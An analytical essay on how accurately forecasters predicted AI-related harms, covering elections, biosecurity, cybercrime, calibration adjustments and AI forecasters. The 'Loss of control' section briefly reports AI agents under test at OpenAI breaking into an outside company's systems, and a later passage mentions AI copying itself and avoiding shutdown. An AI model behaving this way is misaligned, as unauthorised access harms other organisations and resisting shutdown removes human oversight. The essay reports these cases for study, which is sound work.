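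The 2025 survey's underestimates of hacking skill and of help with biological and chemical weapons are more worrying, because both abilities lead fairly directly to harm. To meet OpenAI's "high" rating for such weapons, a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents were right to doubt that a model would help experts in this way, but wrong to doubt that one would help people with basic training. To forecast harm, even someone who had predicted the rating would have had to guess how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards would stop them, and how many of the rest would fail for lack of equipment or patience.

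## How forecasts of AI harm turned out

Far fewer forecasts of AI harm than of AI capability have been tested against outcomes. The best-known warnings gave no probability, and most forecasts that did give one have deadlines years away. The cases that can be checked, in elections, biosecurity, cybercrime and the control of AI systems, are too few for an average score to mean much. They are still useful because forecasters overestimated some harms and underestimated others, for different reasons.

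### Elections

In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections around the world, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest short-term risk. The Forum also warned that AI was amplifying false information. This was a ranking, though many people took it as a forecast that AI would disrupt elections. According to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-Term Risks*, 1,490 experts rated the severity of each risk, and extreme weather came second for the next two years. Testing the ranking would require comparing the damage from false information with the damage from extreme weather, and the two have no common unit. The ranking also covered false information from every source, so it could be right even if AI contributed little.

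Other warnings were more dramatic but no easier to test, because they didn't specify how many votes AI would change, or where. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, quotes a prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and notes that 86% of the AI researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

After the 2024 US election, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in a WIRED database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Cruder fakes, such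 as staged or selectively edited videos, were also more common. A US project that documented false claims about the election found seven times as many of these as AI-generated ones, and in Bangladesh there were over 20 times as many.

Counting fakes is a weak way to measure harm, though. A database can include only the fakes that somebody spotted, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that theirs may have many gaps. Another list, started a few months earlier, has 133 entries. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether anyone voted differently.

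Research on persuasion is a better reason to think the effect was small. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 49 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another study, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. Fakes compete for the same voters' attention, so they could become cheap and convincing, as the warnings predicted, without changing many votes. But those experiments tested ordinary campaigning, and a fake confession released the night before a close vote might work differently.

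Kapoor and Narayanan had said before 2024 that the fears were exaggerated. That counts in their favour as forecasters, but it also means they were partly judging their own forecast. PolitiFact's *Not the AI Election* reports a similar view from the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who said AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's final weeks, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief. Another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes did seem effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Both could be right, because the warnings did not specify whether the harm was changed votes or a more hostile campaign.

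By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) was describing a much larger volume of fakes ahead of November's midterms. It also reported that most state laws on the subject only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. The increase supports part of the 2024 warnings, but it came after the Forum's two-year period had ended. A forecast that comes true late can still help someone deciding whether to prepare, but it counts as a miss when scored against its deadline. The midterms need the same test as 2024, because a large number of fakes doesn't by itself show that voters were misled.

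### Biosecurity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The organisers then asked for the same probability assuming AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

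Most of the experts surveyed thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were at least five years too late, much like those of the forecasters who underestimated AI's scores in mathematics and programming.

The experts may not now believe the risk is 1.5%, because they gave that figure for a situation most of them thought was years away. An expert who learns that AI has already passed the test could conclude either that the world is more dangerous or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it seemed, and only asking the experts again would show which.

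The outcome will not settle the matter either. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the evidence will favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.012 to 1. At those annual rates, it would take about 248 years without an epidemic for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. An epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but investigators would still have to work out whether AI had played any part.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a laboratory trial that tested one step on the way to harm. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters predicted how many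 novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row represent about five people and four people, a difference too small to show that AI made novices worse. But the trial does show that the forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1 in 200.

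The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though with only 17 of them the gap between the groups is uncertain. One plausible reason is that people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is to learn. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI benchmarks in XPT but more accurate here.

Learning the result changed forecasts of an outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change seems reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs, and some human-caused outbreaks would be accidents. Forecasters also thought that if a later trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the risk would only about double.

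*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points the opposite way. It found that AI could bring people with little training in biology up to or above experts' level, but on tasks done at a computer. The most likely explanation for both results is that forecasters underestimated what AI knows about biology and overestimated how much that knowledge helps a beginner do lab work. The trial's models are also out of date. Forecasters who had seen the trial's result expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, close agreement for a group whose first forecast was five times too high. They had all just seen the same result, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right this time.

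### Cybercrime

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the losses that victims report each year, so cybercrime forecasts are easy to check. In May 2022, Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked forecasters whether that year's losses would reach $9 billion, up from $6.9 billion in 2021. The 35 people who answered gave a combined probability of 81%, and the total came to $10.3 billion. The forecast was good, but one success is weak evidence of how well they would do on other questions.

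Losses had doubled to nearly $21 billion by 2025, a rise of about 27% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how large they would be if AI progresses slowly or rapidly until 2030. The last column below shows how large losses would be if they kept growing by 27% a year.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
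| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

By 2031, the trend exceeds even the experts' median forecast for rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, since few quantities keep doubling every three years. But if losses reach $70 billion, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between that and the slow-progress forecast to AI, because the old trend alone would have taken losses higher. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

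The totals don't isolate AI's share, which the FBI first reported for 2025. That year, 22,364 complaints with an AI connection accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or about 4%, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). SecureWorld calls this a floor, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said the figure could be too low. This is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message.

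LEAP's two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, nearly seven times the losses the FBI linked to AI in 2025. The gap could mean that the FBI is missing most of AI's contribution, that the experts expect that contribution to grow enormously within a year, or that they are overstating how much the pace of AI progress matters over such a short period. The 2026 total won't show which explanation is right. Reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and some of that rise could be due to a larger share of victims reporting.

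The worldwide baseline is much less certain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the annual cost at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI notes that a 20% rise, or $100 billion, would cross damage thresholds often used to define a major AI harm, but nobody could detect such a rise in a total this uncertain. Even the direction of AI's effect is unclear. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), the technical report on the same estimate, says that AI's net effect could be positive and calls for more modelling and data. A better test would repeat the same victim survey every year and compare crimes that AI makes much easier, such as impersonation, with crimes it barely affects.

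### Loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into an outside company's computer systems. None of the surveys, tournaments or market questions described so far had asked for the probability of such an event. It would not count under LEAP's question on AI-driven harm because it fell far below the thresholds.

Safety researchers have long argued in general terms that capable systems might take steps their developers never intended. That argument deserves little credit as a forecast of the incident, because it gave no date or probability and would have fitted an incident in 2036 equally well. It would have been easy to write a question that could be scored, such as whether an AI developer would disclose before the end of 2026 that a system under test had entered another organisation's computers without permission. Even then, the answer would depend on disclosure as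 well as on escapes, since it would be "no" if the company kept quiet.

Forecasters can be scored only on harms that someone thought to ask about, so a group could do well on every question and still be surprised by a harm that no question covered.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose each of 20 harms has a 20% chance of happening if nobody does anything, and a 5% chance if governments and companies take precautions. Forecasters announce the 20% figure, everybody takes precautions, and on average one harm happens instead of four. Someone who compared that result with the forecast would conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated the danger fourfold, even though their estimate of the risk without precautions was correct.

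Forecasters can avoid this problem by including the response in the forecast. If they think there is an 80% chance that people will take precautions, the overall probability of each harm is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

People can score the 8% forecast whatever happens because it has no conditions, but they can score the 20% forecast only if nobody acts. "Business as usual" forecasts, like the main figures from the MIT Delphi study, therefore can't be tested once policy changes.

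The 2025 biosecurity study usefully asked experts for forecasts both with and without new safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI models were also protected against being tricked into helping, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material were legally required to screen customers and orders. If governments adopt those rules, the experts' forecast should be judged by the 0.4% figure rather than the 1.25%.

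When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it, so that claim needs its own evidence. The 2024 elections offer some both for and against it. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them enacted in 2024. Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering election questions before the US vote. A political consultant who used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the tactic.

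Prevention doesn't seem to be the main reason the predicted harm failed to appear. Most of the state laws require only a label, and a federal judge put one of California's on hold. Rules against deceptive robocalls predate worries about AI by years. American laws also can't explain why Kapoor and Narayanan found that AI had much less impact than feared in other countries that voted in 2024. If campaigns had wanted to mislead voters but feared the new laws, they could have used cheap methods that didn't require AI, as many did.

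In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable version of its GPT-2 language model, partly for fear that people would use it to generate misinformation. No wave of misinformation followed, possibly because of OpenAI's caution. But in 2023 Meta openly released LLaMA, a far more powerful model, and Kapoor and Narayanan report no evidence that anyone used it to persuade voters on a large scale. Holding back GPT-2 therefore probably wasn't what prevented the harm.

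The 2026 midterms could provide a similar test. In April, an elections specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology urged social media platforms to renew the safety commitments they had made for 2024, according to The American Prospect. If platforms did less in 2026 and AI still had little effect on voters, it would be harder to argue that their efforts had protected the 2024 elections.

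### Correcting for measured pessimism

If a group of forecasters reliably overestimates the probability of bad events, someone can measure the error and subtract it. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about the state of American democracy, has done this. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 bad events that the experts had forecast and whose outcomes were known, such as deadly violence over an election result. The experts had given these events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44%, and 11% of the events happened.

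Experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, but still overestimated the probability of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Experts who had completed ten or more surveys did better than those who had completed one or two. This may be because people learn from taking part or because the most alarmed lose interest, and Little's comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

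The experts could still tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%. To adjust new forecasts, Little fitted a smooth curve to how often events happened at each level of the median forecast. This lowered a forecast of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%, but hardly changed the very highest.

The adjustment made a large difference to accuracy, measured by the Brier score.

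| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, unadjusted | 0.20 |
| Median of the experts, unadjusted | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

Giving every event a 22% chance would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, the same as the experts' raw median. The experts' pessimism had cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge, and the adjustment recovered it. The gain on new events will probably be smaller, because Little appears to have fitted and tested the curve on the same 69 events. Many of those events also depended on Donald Trump, so they amount to fewer than 69 independent tests.

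Experts who overestimate bad events may still judge the present accurately. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for bias in the experts' ratings of American democracy across 19 surveys and found none. Similarly, an AI researcher could describe fairly what today's models can do and still exaggerate future harms, or the reverse.

Bright Line Watch now publishes adjusted forecasts beside the raw ones. In July 2026 it asked experts whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the midterms. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports an adjusted forecast of 14%, close to the 17% on Metaculus, while three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%. The group also keeps settled and annulled questions in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), so that readers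 can check the record behind the adjustment.

Nobody can yet do the same for AI harm, first because too few forecasts have been settled. Suppose that experts give each of 100 independent harms a 10% chance. If those probabilities are right, about ten of the harms should happen, but there is a 6% chance that five or fewer will. So 100 settled questions would be barely enough to show that experts had overstated the risk twofold. For harms given a 1% chance, it would take about 1,000.

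The settled questions would also have to resemble the forecasts that people want to correct. Bright Line Watch's experts gave many of their events probabilities between 10% and 90%, so its curve can't be used to correct a forecast of 0.3%. A curve fitted to forecasts of fraud would be no better for correcting forecasts of extinction. Halving LEAP's 5% because political scientists' forecasts were about twice as high as they should have been would mean assuming that two different groups make the same mistake about unrelated subjects.

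AI forecasts would probably need several corrections, because forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how much it helped novices in a laboratory. A forecast of an AI-enabled epidemic depends on both, so a single correction could make it less accurate. Organisers would need to measure each error separately. They would also need to ask about good and neutral events, to learn whether forecasters overestimate bad news in particular or change of any kind. Little's study had only nine neutral events, too few to tell which was true of the political scientists.

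They would also need to record which precautions people took, or the correction would treat every prevented harm as an exaggeration. And they would need conditional forecasts whose outcomes are known, because many forecasts of AI harm assume a certain pace of progress or a certain policy. Bright Line Watch asked its experts what would follow if, for instance, a losing candidate refused to concede. It says their answers are probably too pessimistic as well, but it has no past data on conditional forecasts to adjust them with.

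## Testing forecasts that will not be settled in time

Bright Line Watch could correct its experts' pessimism because 69 of their forecasts had known outcomes. Nobody will know the outcome of a forecast about 2100 in time to correct it this way. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to check such forecasts, including the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, early signs of danger, and the forecasts of other people and AI models.

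Betting markets can't help test forecasts of extinction. Nobody would be left to pay or collect the winnings, so the price of a bet on extinction would stay near zero whatever traders believed. Alexander adds that markets can cover only observable events that allow payouts, which also rules out questions about what would have happened under a different policy.

### Accuracy on questions that have settled

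If the people who forecast the next three years best also agreed about 2100, that would be a reason to prefer their estimate. XPT's organisers designed the tournament partly to test whether they did. After 38 questions had settled, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

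This is good evidence against a strong link. With 169 participants, chance alone would usually produce a correlation of no more than about 0.15 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.5 would have stood out. It is much weaker evidence against a modest link, because 38 questions are a poor measure of skill. Noise in the measure shrinks any correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

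Reliability here means how closely people's scores on one set of questions would match their scores on another similar set. If reliability were 0.3 (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14, which is small enough to be mistaken for chance.

The mix of subjects could also hide a link between worry about AI and accuracy in forecasting it. Expecting fast change made the XPT experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If people who worry about AI generally expect fast change, a single score for both subjects would make them look average.

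Even a clear correlation would be limited evidence about extinction forecasts, since someone who is good at forecasting hydrogen prices may not be good at forecasting extinction. Given the null result, neither camp can claim that XPT's better forecasters were on its side.

More XPT questions settle in 2030, and the Institute plans to test whether accuracy over about three years predicts accuracy over five to eight. That would be a small step towards testing longer forecasts. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

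### Early signs that would change minds

A question that settles soon can help with a distant one if its answer would change people's estimates. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for such questions. This was the project that Karger said had produced very little convergence. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts. These experts were there to represent a view, so their median doesn't represent experts in general.

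The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding.

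The participants were looking for what the Institute calls cruxes, questions settling by 2030 whose answers would move their estimates most. Here is how a crux might look to one person from each group, with invented numbers in every row but the first:

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, as estimated now | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that evaluators find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030 | 40% | 30% |
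| Chance of catastrophe if they find it | 32% | 0.33% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 12% | 0.03% |

The weighted average of the last two rows must equal the first. For the concerned forecaster, 0.4 × 32% + 0.6 × 12% = 20%. If the average were 25%, the forecaster would expect to end up at 25% and should forecast 25% now.

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their own forecast. At 20%, the concerned forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. After learning what the evaluators found, they expect

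0.4 × (0.32 × 0.68) + 0.6 × (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.150

An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce the score to zero. The crux reduces it by 0.0096, which makes it worth 6% as much as the oracle. In the actual project, at least half of the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as an oracle.

The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. In the example the gap is now 19.9 points. It would widen to 31.7 if the evaluators found the ability and shrink to 12.0 if they didn't. Taking the chance that they find it as 35%, midway between the two forecasts, the average gap afterwards is 18.9 points. The crux closes about one point, or 5%. The same result comes from a shorter formula:

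expected narrowing = ½ × (difference in their chances of a yes) × (sum of how far a yes rather than a no would move each of them)

which is ½ × 0.10 × (20 + 0.3), or 1.0 points. If the two people agreed on how likely the evaluators were to find the ability, the first bracket would be zero, and they should expect to be as far apart after the answer as before. A question can only be expected to bring people together if they already disagree about its answer.

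The result was almost the same for one of the best real cruxes. This was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair, or about 5%. Sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. AI's near-term economic effects and many of the abilities people usually argue about were not strong cruxes.

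Ten independent questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of it. Combining cruxes would close less, because their answers would overlap. For example, an AI that can copy itself is probably also good at writing software. The Institute doesn't know how large the overlap is. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a method that suits this problem better, asking experts to arrange questions in a tree where the answer to one changes the probabilities of those further along.

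Events by 2030 can settle little of the disagreement, partly because much of it is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects the danger in a few centuries has little reason to change their mind if little has happened by 2030.

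The participants' stated reactions are forecasts too, and people may not react as they predict. In 2030, the organisers could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and see whether a demonstration persuaded the sceptics who said it would.

### Predicting other forecasters

Without an outcome, organisers can't pay forecasters for being right, and unpaid forecasters may not try very hard. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest paying them for predicting one another's forecasts. The organisers split skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

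Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers may encourage them to guess what is popular, but Karger and colleagues argue that it rewards careful work if they expect careful work from the others. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Everyone answering zero is a stable outcome, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

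In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions that settled within a month, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, another could win prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third was offered a lottery unrelated to accuracy. The median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the superforecaster group and −0.34 for the lottery group, on a scale where zero is the lottery group's average error and lower is better. So paying people to predict superforecasters worked about as well as paying them to be right. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better.

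The result may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because the method is only as reliable as its target. The target here was the answers of 17 superforecasters, who were more accurate than everyone else, with a median of −0.87. Nobody knows how accurate the target would be for a catastrophe in 2100.

Karger and colleagues then used the method on a question that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each estimated how many American lives 13 policies against Covid would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But they greatly underestimated how many people would die without any new policy. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

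The death toll could be checked, unlike the effects of the policies. Agreement between the teams would have looked reassuring if it had been the only evidence available. The scoring may discourage a forecaster from correcting an error that everyone else makes. Someone who privately expected 379,000 deaths, but thought the other team would say 280,000, stood to earn more by saying 280,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

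On AI, the risk of a shared error is greater. Two teams of XPT's superforecasters would probably have agreed that the chance of extinction was near 0.38%, and two teams of its AI experts that it was near 3%. Both pairs would have earned their prizes, though at least one pair would have been wrong. Karger and colleagues propose countering expected bias by recruiting people with strong records, but those records come from short-run questions, and XPT found no sign that people who were more accurate on such questions held any particular view of the risk by 2100.

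XPT also paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the arguments better, or they may have held typical views, which helps because people tend to assume that others think as they do. According to Hadshar, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so low estimates were fairly typical. The finding would be more convincing if it also held for predictions about a group of mostly worried experts.

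### LEAP's forecast of its own vote

LEAP's 2025 question about how its own panel will judge AI progress at the end of 2030 resembles reciprocal scoring. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After titotal and another reader objected, it changed this to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. Their best answer, when the Institute scores them by squared error, is

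0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%

Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would mean that a panel member thought rapid progress only about 11% likely. But a member who misread the question as asking for their own probability could also have answered 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it this way. Nobody knows how many others did, so nobody can convert the 23% back into a probability.

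The Institute defended the design by arguing that a stubborn member who would call any outcome rapid can still usefully forecast what colleagues will say. That is true, but readers can't tell from a single number how much of it reflects the member's view of AI and how much reflects their view of the panel. The correction removed a false statement from the report, but the report still doesn't give the probability that most readers wanted.

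### AI models as forecasters

AI models can answer hundreds of questions about 2100 without dropping out, and organisers can question them again every week. But their forecasts for 2100 are as hard to check as anyone else's, so the argument for trusting those forecasts depends on how accurate the models are on other questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If Cassi's system, the top performer, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

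AI forecasters improved just as quickly on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters led the bots by 9 to 20 points on the platform's scoring system in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In July 2026, Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AIs about five points behind the professionals and predicted that they would catch up in about six months. By early September, AI models had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

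Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that so many AI systems have been tried that one would eventually pass the mark by luck. The objection about old forecasts doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines competed at the same time.

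A weakness that matters more for AI harm is that forecasters can see the current price on the prediction platforms that supply half of ForecastBench's questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had seen. It found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 on the same questions with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50.

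Those simple models lack the tools that the best systems use, so the figures overstate the problem. Still, much of the skill on these questions seems to come from other people's forecasts, and there is no reliable market price for an AI catastrophe.

### What AI models forecast about AI

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO in September 2026, its four models gave these median forecasts for a global catastrophe caused by AI. The last column is approximate because the Institute took each median separately.

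| Deadline | Chance by then | Average chance per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

In the models, the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050, when it is almost 30 times as high as in the coming year. A quiet period up to 2030 would therefore be almost no evidence against the 6% forecast for 2050. That is three times the LEAP experts' estimate for the same year, although the two forecasts are fairly close for 2030.

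The range for 2050, from 1.5% to 7.5%, makes the models look more divided than they were. Three of the four were fairly close together, between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 was far below them at 1.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts must average 6%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, both are at least 4.5%.

Using AI models as forecasters avoids the selection that comes from people's career choices and ignored invitations, but the Institute still has to choose the models. At the launch, two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the forecasts were about both companies' products. Each company's training choices could affect the answers even if it didn't intend them to.

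The models could also inherit a skew from what people have written about AI risk, and the forecasts for 2050 give a small clue to how much. Anthropic trained both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, presumably on much of the same material, yet Fable 5.1's figure was at least three times that of Opus 5. So the training text alone can't determine a model's forecast, but it could still push all four forecasts up or down together.

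ForecastBench compares models with and without the market price, which suggests a way to measure part of this. The Institute could run AIRO's models twice, once with access to published estimates such as those from XPT and LEAP, and once with those estimates removed from everything the models can look up. If the forecasts differed a lot between the two runs, AIRO would be partly repeating the surveys. The test wouldn't detect the influence of estimates a model had learned in training, so a small difference would be less informative than a large one.

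### Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over

Mistakes about rare events barely affect scores on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose each of a set of events has a true chance of 0.5%, and a model forecasts 5% for each. The error worsens its average Brier score by only 0.045², or about 0.002. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' advantage over the market price on ForecastBench was 0.017. A model could overestimate the chance of every rare danger tenfold and still match superforecasters by being slightly better on elections and share prices.

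Skill also varies with the kind of question. Alexander reports that when the Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the models had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. This is a serious drawback for forecasting AI harm, where many of the questions are conditional.

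AI models underestimate AI progress, as people do, according to Alexander. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, and AI solved one in September. Some experts he consulted don't think this bias exists. If it does, a forecaster who expects slow progress will probably also expect the dangers too late.

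Anyone will be able to check one of AIRO's forecasts in March 2027. In September 2026, its models' median forecast for the top score on 10 March 2027 was 176 on the capabilities index that the Institute uses to choose the models. The Institute also asked each model how likely an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be if the top score reached the upper quarter of that model's own range. This condition multiplied the catastrophe forecast by 1.42 on average, which would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the score is that high in March, the Institute can ask the same four models again and see whether their forecasts rise by about as much as they did under that condition.
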